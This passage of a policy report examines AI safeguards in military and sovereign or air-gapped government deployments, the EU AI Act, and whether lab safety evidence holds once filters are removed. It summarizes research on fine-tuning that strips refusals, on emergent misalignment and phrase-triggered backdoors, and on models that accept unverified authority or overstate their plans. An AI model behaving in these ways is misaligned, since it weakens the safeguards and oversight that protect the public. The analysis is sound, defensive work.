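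Hegseth also told the Pentagon to eliminate "blockers" in areas including data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". He created the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could therefore waive a safety test that exists only in Pentagon policy. There is no public evidence that it has done so for GenAI.mil, and the months of security testing for ChatGPT suggest that officials did not simply ignore the existing process.

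Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. In a bureaucracy it can also mean getting every office to agree, and Hegseth may have meant that, since the surrounding paragraph is about the speed of adoption. Either way, he was telling officials to accept more risk in order to move faster.

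### Logs, filters and usage reviews

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises "safeguards at the model and platform level" but does not specify what they block, who runs them or whether anyone reviews the results. OpenAI also promises that data on the portal stays inside the government environment. If so, the team that looks for misuse of the public ChatGPT probably cannot see military prompts, and someone inside that environment would have to do that job. Google Cloud (2025) made a narrower promise never to use the Pentagon's data to train its public models, which protects privacy but does not cover who checks for misuse.

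Several service members and officials told DefenseScoop in December that they did not know where their prompts went, who could read them, or how long the portal kept them. Michael's office, which is responsible for the portal, did not answer the outlet's detailed questions before publication.

GenAI.mil may keep a full log of prompts and answers. In August 2025, before the portal opened, the U.S. Army (2025) told the owners of its AI systems to capture both as potential official records. But that guidance covers only the Army, while GenAI.mil serves the whole department, and its purpose is record-keeping, not misuse detection. Searching tens of millions of prompts for misuse would require software to flag suspicious ones and staff to read them, and the Pentagon has not announced that it has either.

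The rules for users are easier to find, though they have not always matched. Navy guidance bars personal and health information from the portal, and MeriTalk reported the same limits for the Marine Corps when it adopted the portal. An undated guide for Marines, Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, allows 36 categories of personal information but bars health and classified data. The Marine Corps may have relaxed its rule on personal information after MeriTalk's report. It is unclear whether the portal can detect and block prohibited data or relies on users not to enter it.

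The U.S. Coast Guard's *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) cites rules of behaviour dated 9 December, the day the portal opened. That control therefore had no lag, or a lag of eight days counting to the Coast Guard message itself.

The portal fell behind most clearly on training. The Pentagon promised free training at launch, but more than a week later DefenseScoop's sources said there was no formal training and no comprehensive guide. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about 3 per cent of the 1.5 million users Michael cited, and there was still a waiting list. By September the Pentagon was offering live and on-demand courses for each of the three products. Hegseth had told users to work with the tool every day, but for several months most of them probably had little or no formal training in it.

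Michael is less worried. He told his audience in June that the portal has "guardrails" and clear policies, and compared it to a web browser, which staff could also use to search for things the Pentagon forbids. The comparison is fair for information that anyone can find online, but weaker for agents, which can take actions as well as retrieve text. It also doesn't address honest mistakes, since a browser shows where a claim came from, while a chatbot can state an invented rule alongside a real one with equal confidence.

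### Who can change the safety settings

The Pentagon's launch announcements for Gemini and Grok do not mention who can adjust the models' filters, and press reports do not settle it. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* says that Google and OpenAI let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI's announcement supports this for ChatGPT, which it describes as "supporting all lawful uses". The claim about Google is plausible but unconfirmed. Hegseth's 180-day deadline for adding such language to contracts passed on 8 July, before Grok and ChatGPT launched, so their contracts may well include it.

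Permission to use a model for any lawful purpose also does not by itself include permission to change its settings. For example, a filter might block a military lawyer's question about chemical weapons for a treaty review, even though the work is lawful and the contract allows it. The Pentagon could ask the vendor to loosen the filter, and the clause would strengthen its case. Whether the Pentagon could loosen the filter itself depends on who controls the software, and no document or company statement establishes who controls Google's or xAI's.

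It is also unclear whether OpenAI's three red lines apply to ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI announced them for classified networks 19 days after its announcement about the portal. In August its head of government sales, Joe Larson, promised "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions", but he did not mention the red lines in his statement to Nextgov/FCW. The portal is meant for paperwork, but a model's ability to summarize logistics reports can also be used on personal information about Americans.

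### The White House talks of August 2026

While the Pentagon was preparing these launches, the White House was developing a voluntary framework for evaluating the safety of AI models more broadly, which it finished by a deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It did invite AI companies to review the framework, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

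Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described talks between officials and companies about secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Large technology companies proposed ideas that would protect their federal contracts, so they had a commercial interest in the rules they were helping to shape. The framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

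Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the tests for cyberattack skills might help an attacker or let a company train its model to pass them. But the White House also withheld the framework's scope, so outsiders could not tell in August whether it covered the separate versions of models that run on government networks. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government launched that month with no public statement about whether they had been tested under it.

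Michael had already said in June that he was concerned about "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos, and that companies have a duty to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Three months earlier, he had told a court that Anthropic's influence over its own model was a danger to the Pentagon.

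These positions are compatible if companies must stop criminals and foreign states from misusing their models while the Pentagon decides how to use its own copies. The two responsibilities are hard to separate in practice, because the same training and filters restrict the Pentagon as well as criminals and foreign states, and a company can do little to safeguard a model on a network where it can't see the prompts.

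### Speed or testing first

Officials justify moving quickly by citing competition with China and other rivals. Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that the Pentagon cannot work with models that are "months or years old". ExecutiveGov quoted Michael as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Michael also cited time savings, giving the example of an annual report to Congress that AI could help draft in five hours instead of 200.

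Deploying AI quickly can also improve safety. Before the portal opened, some service members used public chatbots for military paperwork, and one official worried that this was leaking sensitive data. An approved tool gives them less reason to use public ones. With quick updates, they also get any safety improvements in newer models sooner.

Testing matters because people act on the answers. Service members asked DefenseScoop whether they should use the portal for risk assessments at a rifle range or weather analysis for drone flights, and who would be to blame if an error got someone killed. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company EdgeRunner AI sells its own systems to the military, said adoption needs "discipline and transparency" and that users don't know what is in the models' training data. He has a commercial reason to criticize his rivals, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon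 Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* also quotes an expert who warned that these systems can be "quite unreliable" and that people may trust them too much.

Much of the testing that critics want need not delay a launch, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Security testers need the finished government environment, but anyone can test a commercial model's behaviour on the day of its release. The Pentagon could give each new model a fixed set of invented military documents, trick questions and prohibited requests while DISA and the NSA do their work, then repeat a sample on the installed version. If the results were poor, officials could hold the model back or limit what staff use it for. A 30-day target would leave enough time for this if someone were responsible for it and had the authority to stop a launch.

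## Sovereign clouds and disconnected systems outside the US government

Few governments have the Pentagon's power to negotiate with AI laboratories. Most buy a standard product from a large American cloud company, which publishes manuals for it. These manuals make the product's safety controls easier to identify than those of a classified US cloud.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all advertise products as a way to achieve sovereignty, but these products exclude the vendor to different degrees and have quite different consequences for safety. Microsoft and Google sell systems that run in the customer's own building with no outside connection. Amazon runs a separate cloud for Europe that stays connected to the internet.

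### Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud

In February 2026, Phillips announced in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* that customers could run large AI models on their own hardware with no connection to Microsoft. The models are available through Foundry Local, which runs on Azure Local, Microsoft's platform for customers' on-premises servers. Both are part of Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud.

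At first Microsoft offered the large models only to "qualified customers". It released a preview for single servers in April and one for larger installations in June. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026), Foundry Local on Azure Local became generally available at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, when Microsoft also released a preview of a service for running AI agents.

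Phillips's announcement covers hardware, data protection and technical support, but does not mention content filters, misuse monitoring or safety evaluation. Phillips does promise "consistent governance and policy enforcement", but the policy tool that Microsoft includes in disconnected systems enforces an organization's standards when administrators create new resources, such as virtual machines. It does not restrict what users can ask a model.

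### The path of a prompt

Suppose a caseworker at an immigration ministry asks a model to summarize an asylum file. Her application sends the prompt to an address on the ministry's network, in the same format that OpenAI's commercial service uses. Foundry Local checks an access key or identity token and passes the prompt to an inference engine, which runs the model from a copy on local storage. The answer returns to the application by the same route, and no step requires a connection outside the building.

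All the checks on this route concern who is asking. Microsoft's June 2026 description mentions no content filter, so the model's trained refusals may be the only protection against a harmful answer. In its commercial cloud service, by contrast, Microsoft applies content filters by default to models from its catalogue.

Microsoft wrote the June description while the product was in preview and may have added a filter before the general release. A ministry can check by sending a few prohibited test prompts and seeing whether anything other than the model responds.

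### Filters as a separate product

Microsoft does make filters that customers can run on their own servers. It packages Azure AI Content Safety, the service behind its default cloud filters, in self-contained programs called containers. Microsoft lists one container that scores text for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, and another that does the same for images. A third, Prompt Shields, detects jailbreak attempts in users' prompts and hidden instructions in documents the model reads.

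The ministry's developers would have to build these containers into each application. Before calling the model, the application would send the prompt and the asylum file to Prompt Shields. It would send the model's answer to the text filter before showing it to the caseworker. A developer could forget a step, as with separate calls to Amazon's Guardrails. The ministry would also have to choose its own thresholds, since asylum files often describe violence and a strict filter would block many legitimate summaries.

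Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the filters can run offline. According to the page about the containers, customers should request approval for disconnected use. But Microsoft's list of containers that can run offline omits Content Safety, though it includes speech, translation and document-reading tools. The list may be out of date, because Microsoft advertised a disconnected version when it announced the containers.

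Microsoft also approves offline containers only for organizations that it considers strategic customers or partners and that have a good reason to stay offline. It could therefore approve a small agency for the offline model but refuse it the filter.

The filter containers entered public preview on 24 September 2024, more than 16 months before Microsoft offered the large models, so a customer with approval to run the filter offline could have had it in place from the start. However, Microsoft's undated page on the containers still describes them as a preview that does not meet its requirements for stability and support. A cautious ministry might accept the finished models but reject the filter for that reason.

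Other companies may fill some of the gap. Microsoft's *Accelerate Edge AI Development with Foundry Local* (2026) describes ShieldFlow, a product from Liquid AI that removes sensitive data from prompts and tries to prevent prompt injection (instructions planted to hijack a model). Organizations can adapt it to their own policies. But it runs on individual Windows devices, so a ministry with a central server would have to install it on every employee's computer or use something else.

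### Logs and safety tests

Disconnected Azure Local systems include tools for monitoring servers and collecting troubleshooting logs, which would help an engineer find out why a model had stopped answering. Recording prompts and answers is a separate function, and Microsoft does not list it among Foundry Local's features.

Microsoft's offline containers keep their own usage records, but only to measure consumption. A sample record contains the name of a meter and a quantity. These records could show an investigator how much someone had used a service, but not what they had asked.

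The ministry could record prompts and answers in its own application. It would then need to protect the log, which would contain copies of many asylum files, and assign someone to search it for misuse. That person should not report to the managers whose staff they are checking.

Safety tests are easier to arrange because many can take place before the model goes behind the air gap. A technical news site, baeke.info (2026), describes a Microsoft sample program that downloads a model from the Foundry Local catalogue and runs it on a local machine. The program reports how often attacks make the model produce violent, hateful or sexual content or material about self-harm. It cannot run at a disconnected site because Microsoft's cloud generates the attacks and scores the answers.

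A ministry could run these tests on a connected machine and then copy the same model file to its disconnected system. The tests would show how easily someone could manipulate the model, but they would not reveal weaknesses in the ministry's application or malicious instructions in its confidential files. The ministry would therefore still need to do some testing on site.

Microsoft does include a tool for building and evaluating chat assistants in Edge RAG, an on-premises product that answers questions from an organization's own documents. In the product's transparency note, Microsoft advises customers to test regularly for bias and to have people review sensitive decisions. For safety-critical uses, it makes the deploying organization responsible for oversight and for checking the answers.

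### How updates arrive

At an air-gapped site, someone has to carry in every update. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* gives the size of the management software's files as more than 250 GB. It lists eight builds numbered from 2508 to 2604, apparently for August 2025 to April 2026, so a customer who wanted every version would have to carry in a new one almost every month.

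Microsoft's support policy for Azure Local requires customers to stay within six months of the latest release. A ministry could therefore be almost six months behind and still comply. Its models or filters could be even older, since the policy covers only the platform.

Microsoft lets customers choose when to update their filter containers but generally supports only the current version. A new version may need a new licence file and can fail to start without it. The ministry should design its applications to stop if the filter does not respond, or a failed update could leave staff using the model unfiltered.

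Sites that connect occasionally are easier to update. *Bringing AI to the Factory Floor with Foundry Local* (liranlyabock_microsoft, 2026) explains that Microsoft can manage their software upgrades automatically. The local system keeps running on its last instructions while the link is down and catches up when it returns. If a site connected once a month, an urgent fix might take up to a month to arrive.

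### Protection from the vendor

Much of what companies sell as sovereignty protects the customer from the vendor. In October 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Microsoft would have European partners oversee its engineers' access. This could stop an engineer from looking at a ministry's data without permission, but it wouldn't stop a ministry employee from using the model to look up a former spouse.

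Some critics also doubt that the protection from the vendor is sufficient. LeMagIT's *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local* (2026) argues that running AI locally makes a customer's operations more resilient but leaves the customer exposed to US law. The article calls Bleu, a French-owned cloud that runs Microsoft's software, the only sovereign option.

An air gap removes part of that exposure, since Microsoft cannot hand over prompts it has never received. But a US order could presumably stop Microsoft from supplying updates, including better filters and safer models. A government worried about this should ask which parts of the system would keep working without Microsoft, and for how long.

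### Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud can keep more of the provider's safeguards than a disconnected system can, because it stays connected and AWS can install a new model or filter without waiting for each ministry to import it.

Amazon's sovereign cloud has offered fewer models than its ordinary regions. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that Amazon announced an expansion of Bedrock in the sovereign cloud over "the coming months". The main additions announced were Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) from Mistral AI and OpenAI. Claude and OpenAI's closed GPT models were not among them.

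It is less certain which Guardrails features the region offers. AWS includes the Guardrails manual in its European documentation but warns that features may vary by region. For details, it refers sovereign cloud customers to general tables of models and features by region. A feature table that AWS published on 31 December 2025 was still a draft for a private preview. The manual describes what Guardrails can do in general, so it doesn't confirm that each filter works in the European region.

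The bedrock-mantle endpoint lacks Guardrails in Europe, as it does in GovCloud. GovCloud customers can use Guardrails with OpenAI's open-weight models through the other endpoint. If Amazon offers these models only through bedrock-mantle in Europe, agencies there will have to check prompts and answers through separate calls.

A ministry can quickly check whether the model it wants to use supports guardrails by creating a guardrail in the European region and attaching it to a request to that model. The request will fail if the model does not support them.

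### Gemini on air-gapped hardware

Gemini is a closed model, but Google lets customers run it on hardware in their own data centres. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that the air-gapped version became generally available on 27 August 2025, while the connected version was still in preview, so isolation evidently did not slow this release. Google's named early customers included three Singaporean government agencies, one of them the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies.

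In its ordinary cloud, Google combines Gemini's trained behaviour with filters that customers cannot configure. It is unclear whether Gemini has the same filters at air-gapped sites. They could run there, and a filter that the customer could not turn off would be a stronger safeguard than Microsoft's optional containers. But it might also block legitimate police or intelligence work, and no Google employee would be available to adjust it.

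Google describes the hardware as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", so an agency cannot expect Google to monitor it remotely. The datasheet mentions Grafana and Prometheus, open-source programs that display information such as load and error rates. To detect misuse, an agency would also need a log of the content. Google's gateway for on-site AI may be able to provide one, if that gateway is available on the air-gapped version.

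Google's terms are clearer about updates. If a customer does not pay Google to operate the system, Google promises to supply new versions promptly after their general release and notify the customer, but the customer has to download them. Google's protection against intellectual property lawsuits also excludes claims arising from unsupported versions. This gives customers a financial reason to update, but that reason does not depend on how dangerous the old version is.

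| | Foundry Local, disconnected | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Gemini, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Separate containers, in preview | Guardrails, if the region and endpoint support it | Unclear |
| Jailbreak detection | Prompt Shields, in preview | Guardrails, on the same conditions | Unclear |
| Record of prompts and answers | Customer has to build it | Customer has to turn it on, if the endpoint supports it | Possibly through Google's gateway |
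| Safety evaluation | Customer, partly before installation | Customer, regional tools unclear | Customer, local tools unclear |
| Live monitoring by the provider | No | Possible, through staff in the EU | No |
| Who installs updates | Customer | AWS | Customer, or Google if it operates the system |

The table suggests that the air gap, rather than sovereignty itself, removes most of the provider's safeguards. A ministry that mainly wants European staff and European legal control may be able to keep the provider's live monitoring, but one that won't allow any outside connection has to replace it.

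### Open-weight models

A government can avoid depending on a cloud company by downloading an open-weight model and running it itself. OpenAI released one such model, GPT OSS, in August 2025. In the model card, OpenAI warns that once the weights are public, an attacker can train the model further to remove its refusals, and OpenAI can't add protections to that copy or revoke access to it. OpenAI also warns that organizations using the model may need to add their own safeguards to match those around OpenAI's products.

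Distributors take a similar position. Microsoft tells customers who download a model from its catalogue that they choose where to run it and are responsible for it. It says it has evaluated the models it sells directly, but not others, such as open models from the Hugging Face website. It advises customers to evaluate the safety of both groups of models themselves.

The government gains a lot in return. It can test its copy as often as it likes without telling the developer what it is worried about. It can study the model's internal activity, train the model on its own laws and languages, and keep using a version that has passed its tests. The developer cannot quietly change the model or switch it off. If the government has the staff, it can add filters before and after the model and write rules that suit its work.

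A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them to find out what the training data contained or whether someone hid a flaw in the model. The Pentagon's worry about "model poisoning" therefore applies to open-weight models too, although researchers around the world can examine the same weights for problems.

If someone discovered a phrase that reliably makes a model ignore its training, a laboratory running the model as a commercial service could add a filter and protect all its users at once. With an open-weight model, the laboratory could publish a warning and a better version, but each government would have to notice the warning, test the new version and install it. Meanwhile, an attacker could practise on an exact copy of the government's model without anyone seeing the attempts.

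In Microsoft's example of a disconnected site, workers on an offshore platform use Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to look up safety procedures when the outside connection fails. Neither Alibaba nor Microsoft could see the workers' questions during the outage, which should reassure anyone worried about data reaching China. But if the model gave dangerous advice about handling a chemical, the companies wouldn't find out unless a worker reported it.

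A customer using an open-weight model can still get help from a cloud provider. If a ministry uses GPT OSS through Amazon's European cloud, OpenAI has no control over that copy, but AWS operates the machines and can monitor use or replace the model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for sovereign or disconnected systems. Whether it applies depends largely on what a system is for. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that public or private organizations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

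The Act therefore does not cover an air-gapped system that an intelligence service uses only for national security, but it does cover an identical system at an immigration ministry. Under the Act's preamble, an excluded system comes within the Act's scope if someone uses it, even temporarily, for another purpose, such as law enforcement or public security. If an intelligence service lent its system to the police for an ordinary fraud investigation, the Act would cover that use.

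Many government uses of AI in asylum, policing and public benefits count as high-risk under the Act. A program that helps assess an asylum application would probably be high-risk, while one that only corrects the layout of the file probably would not. Developers of a high-risk system must build in automatic logging. The agency that uses it must monitor how it works, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

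These duties could fill some of the gaps in a product like Foundry Local. A ministry that used it to build its own software for asylum cases might count as both developer and user, in which case it would have to design the logging and keep the logs. The Act requires a record of events that help identify risks, but not necessarily of every prompt and answer, and it does not require a general filter against harmful requests.

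Companies that develop general-purpose models have separate duties, including technical documentation. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation unless their models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Developers of any model that poses systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But a developer whose model runs behind an air gap will usually hear about an incident only if the agency reports it.

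| Part of the Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as asylum and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

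The last two dates come from the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. For high-risk systems that are on the market before the new rules start, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, or less time if the design changes significantly. A ministry that installs a disconnected asylum system now may therefore have several years before the Act requires it to keep logs.

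### Local control and accountability

Governments have good reasons to want these systems. Phillips quotes Gerard Hoffmann, head of the telecoms company Proximus Luxembourg, who calls digital sovereignty "not just a principle but a strategic necessity" for his country. When the machines, logs and administrators are all in one country, a court or data protection authority there can demand access without first arguing with a foreign company about whose law applies.

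A fixed model also helps investigators. If an asylum seeker challenged a decision a year later, an expert could run the same version on the same file and check whether the summary left out something important. The answer might vary a little between runs, but the expert could repeat the test many times. A commercial provider may have retired that version by then. Provider monitoring would be little help to the asylum seeker, since providers look for misuse by customers and rarely publish their findings.

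The weakness of local control is that the agency has to build so much of it. Microsoft's commercial filters work without any effort from the agency. With Foundry Local, the agency has to apply for the filter, connect it to each application, set the thresholds and keep it up to date. A large interior ministry may have the staff to do this well, but a small municipal agency probably does not.

Local control is therefore a reasonable choice for a civilian agency that has technical staff and answers to an outside authority that can inspect its logs. It is much harder to justify for a security service with little independent supervision. Such services are among the most likely to want an air gap, which removes the provider's monitoring, and the AI Act doesn't cover their national security work. Only a national oversight body, a court or a whistleblower could then expose any misuse of a model.

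Governments could reduce the risk when they buy these systems by requiring a working filter and a searchable record of prompts before any offline model goes into use, and by giving an outside inspector access to both. Vendors could help by installing the filter with the model and turning it on by default. An agency with a good reason could still turn it off, but a named official would have to make that decision.

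## Which laboratory safety evidence still applies in restricted systems

Laboratories usually publish a long account of how they tested a model and why they consider its risks acceptable. For an agency choosing a model for a government cloud or an offline server, this may be the best safety evidence available, since the security reviews mostly ignore model behaviour. But these accounts are mainly about the laboratories' own commercial services. Conclusions about the weights alone hold wherever the weights run, while others depend on filters, staff and access rules that a restricted customer may not receive.

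### What the safety claims rest on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is for everyone and has extra filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those filters for people and organizations Anthropic has vetted. When the company launched the previous pair in June, it warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could misuse the model to cause serious damage without safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, then, these weights are fit for public release only because of the filters.

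Some of the card's conclusions about chemical and biological weapons apply to restricted systems better than others. Anthropic judges that the model cannot replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. In one of the tests behind this judgement, experts worked through attack scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards, then scored its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave a median score of 2, and none gave a 4, which meant help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic's conclusion does not depend on a filter, so it should also hold for the same weights on a classified network.

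Anthropic assumes, however, that the model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. The company still rates the risk of catastrophe as low because of the protections around the model, so the rating has no basis in a deployment without them. The protections are real-time classifiers, controls over who is exempt from them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

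OpenAI depends on its safeguards even more clearly in cybersecurity, where a company that releases a model with "Critical" capability relies almost entirely on safeguards to prevent harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it increased its testing of safeguards and security controls. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating outright at launch in November.

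Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company is similarly supposed to add safeguards when a model reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse, and to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable before a general release. It is unclear whether customers running Gemini on air-gapped hardware get the same filters, so they cannot assume that this argument applies to them.

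Claims about misalignment risk depend on both a model's weights and the controls around them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of how Anthropic trained its models. That argument applies wherever the weights are used. Anthropic also relies on monitoring, sandboxes and blocking software to limit harm from its own internal use. It considers catastrophic harm from outside use less likely than from internal use, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Running Claude agents on a Secret network would count as outside use, and Anthropic's internal monitoring would not cover it.

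Outsiders have checked this argument only lightly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal report. The reviewers are from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

The system card's table of contents has no section on government versions of the model or on copies that cloud partners run. Anthropic publishes more about vetted users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity, through which organizations can apply for Mythos. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. These vetted users are the closest published parallel to cleared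 government users, but Anthropic decides who gets an exemption and treats that control as one of its protections.

### When evidence carries over

A safety test covers a model together with its safeguards, the tools it can use and the people who use it. Evidence that one such combination is acceptably safe applies to another only if the two are similar enough in the ways that matter for the claim. Moving a model to a data centre in another state does not change what it knows about viruses, so a test of that knowledge still applies. Removing the filter that blocks questions about viruses could change the risk a great deal, so the agency would need a new test or a good reason to think that some other difference makes up for the missing filter.

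Laboratories do not always test exactly the model they release. METR (2026) based its published findings about Claude Mythos 5.2 on observations of an early version. Those observations date from 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. The findings probably still apply to the released model if the later training was minor. Claude Gov is a bigger departure from the tested models because Anthropic trained it specifically to behave differently from the commercial ones.

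The instructions a developer adds to every conversation can be a safeguard, though a buyer might not think of them as one. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions. An agency that connects the model to its own software and writes its own instructions would lose that improvement.

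Whether laboratory evidence still applies also depends on the model's tools. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that an agent's potential harm grows with its access and the stakes of its task. Tests of a chatbot that drafts reports therefore reveal little about the same model with permission to change files on a military server.

Differences between users can raise or lower the risk. A cleared official is less likely than a random member of the public to want a biological weapon. But Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, which included badly wrong scales and guessed doses. A government scientist could therefore get more dangerous help from the same model than the amateur described in the safety claim.

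Anthropic had to correct a safety rating because its bioweapon filters did not cover one group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs meant for review. In February, Anthropic had called the risk from its models very low without considering these platforms. It now says the risk at that time was low rather than very low.

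The correction was small. Anthropic later used another model to search everything people had typed during those months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. A missing filter therefore does not mean that someone will exploit the gap. But Anthropic could check only because the raw transcripts still existed, so an agency that keeps no prompts could not run the same search.

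### One misuse claim in three deployments

Anthropic's "low" rating for known weapons can serve as a test case. Fable 5.1 runs on Anthropic's commercial service and became available on AWS GovCloud the day its system card was published. No air-gapped version is publicly known, so the last column covers a hypothetical deployment of the same weights under the arrangements Anthropic described in court for Claude Gov.

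| Protection behind the rating | Anthropic's own service | AWS GovCloud | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block in real time | Anthropic runs them | Unclear whether the same ones run | Risk scores only, no blocking |
| Control over exemptions | Anthropic vets users | Unclear who decides | The government decides |
| Threat intelligence | Anthropic's staff investigate misuse | AWS can review stored traffic, with exceptions | Only the government can investigate |
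| Rapid response to a jailbreak | Anthropic changes its own filters | AWS has to install the change | The government has to test and install it |
| Protection of the weights | Anthropic's security | AWS's isolated machines | The classified facility's security |

The GovCloud version could well deserve the same rating, but an agency should first ask AWS whether Anthropic's blocking classifiers run on the agency's requests. Amazon's own Guardrails would not be an equivalent substitute unless someone had tested them on the same weapons questions. The agency should also ask how one company would warn the other. In September, Anthropic (2026) described malicious operations it had disrupted over the previous eight months, including surveillance, cyberattacks and biological misuse, and it used what it learned from each to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic might never learn of a new jailbreak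 tried in GovCloud, because AWS does not share the stored traffic with it.

On the air-gapped network, most of the support for Anthropic's rating is gone. Only the protection of the weights might be stronger than on the commercial service. The risk could still be low, since the network has far fewer users and the government has investigated all of them. But the government could not cite Anthropic's rating to show this. It would have to make a separate argument about people and physical security, and find evidence for it.

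### Training a model to refuse less

A government version may also have different weights, because the laboratory trained it to refuse less or the customer fine-tuned it. Experiments on older models show that such training can also change behavior it was not meant to change.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of compliance with harmful requests, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The model then complied with most of the harmful requests in their test. Fine-tuning on a standard set of harmless instructions also raised the share of harmful answers, from around 5 per cent to around 30 per cent. An agency that fine-tunes a model only on its own routine paperwork could therefore unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

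In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect almost vanished when the researchers trained on the same flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class.

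That comparison is somewhat reassuring about Claude Gov. An analyst who openly asks for help with a classified document is more like the student than the deceived programmer, so training on such requests would not necessarily make a model malicious. A model that the researchers trained to comply with harmful requests also gave few malicious answers to ordinary questions, although it accepted many more harmful requests. The more likely risk of training a model to refuse less is that it will also refuse less often where the laboratory wanted it to keep refusing.

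They also trained a version to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and it then gave malicious answers almost exclusively when that phrase was present. A classification marking could conceivably have the same effect, and tests on unmarked prompts would then miss the problem.

Today's models may respond differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and laboratories know far more about the problem, but recent evidence still gives some cause for concern. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. This matters on government networks, where almost every request implies that the user has authority. Anthropic also noticed that the version without safeguards overstated what its plans could achieve, and it suspects that removing the safeguards made this worse, which would suggest that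 a more compliant model may also be less reliable.

### What the safeguards have to contain

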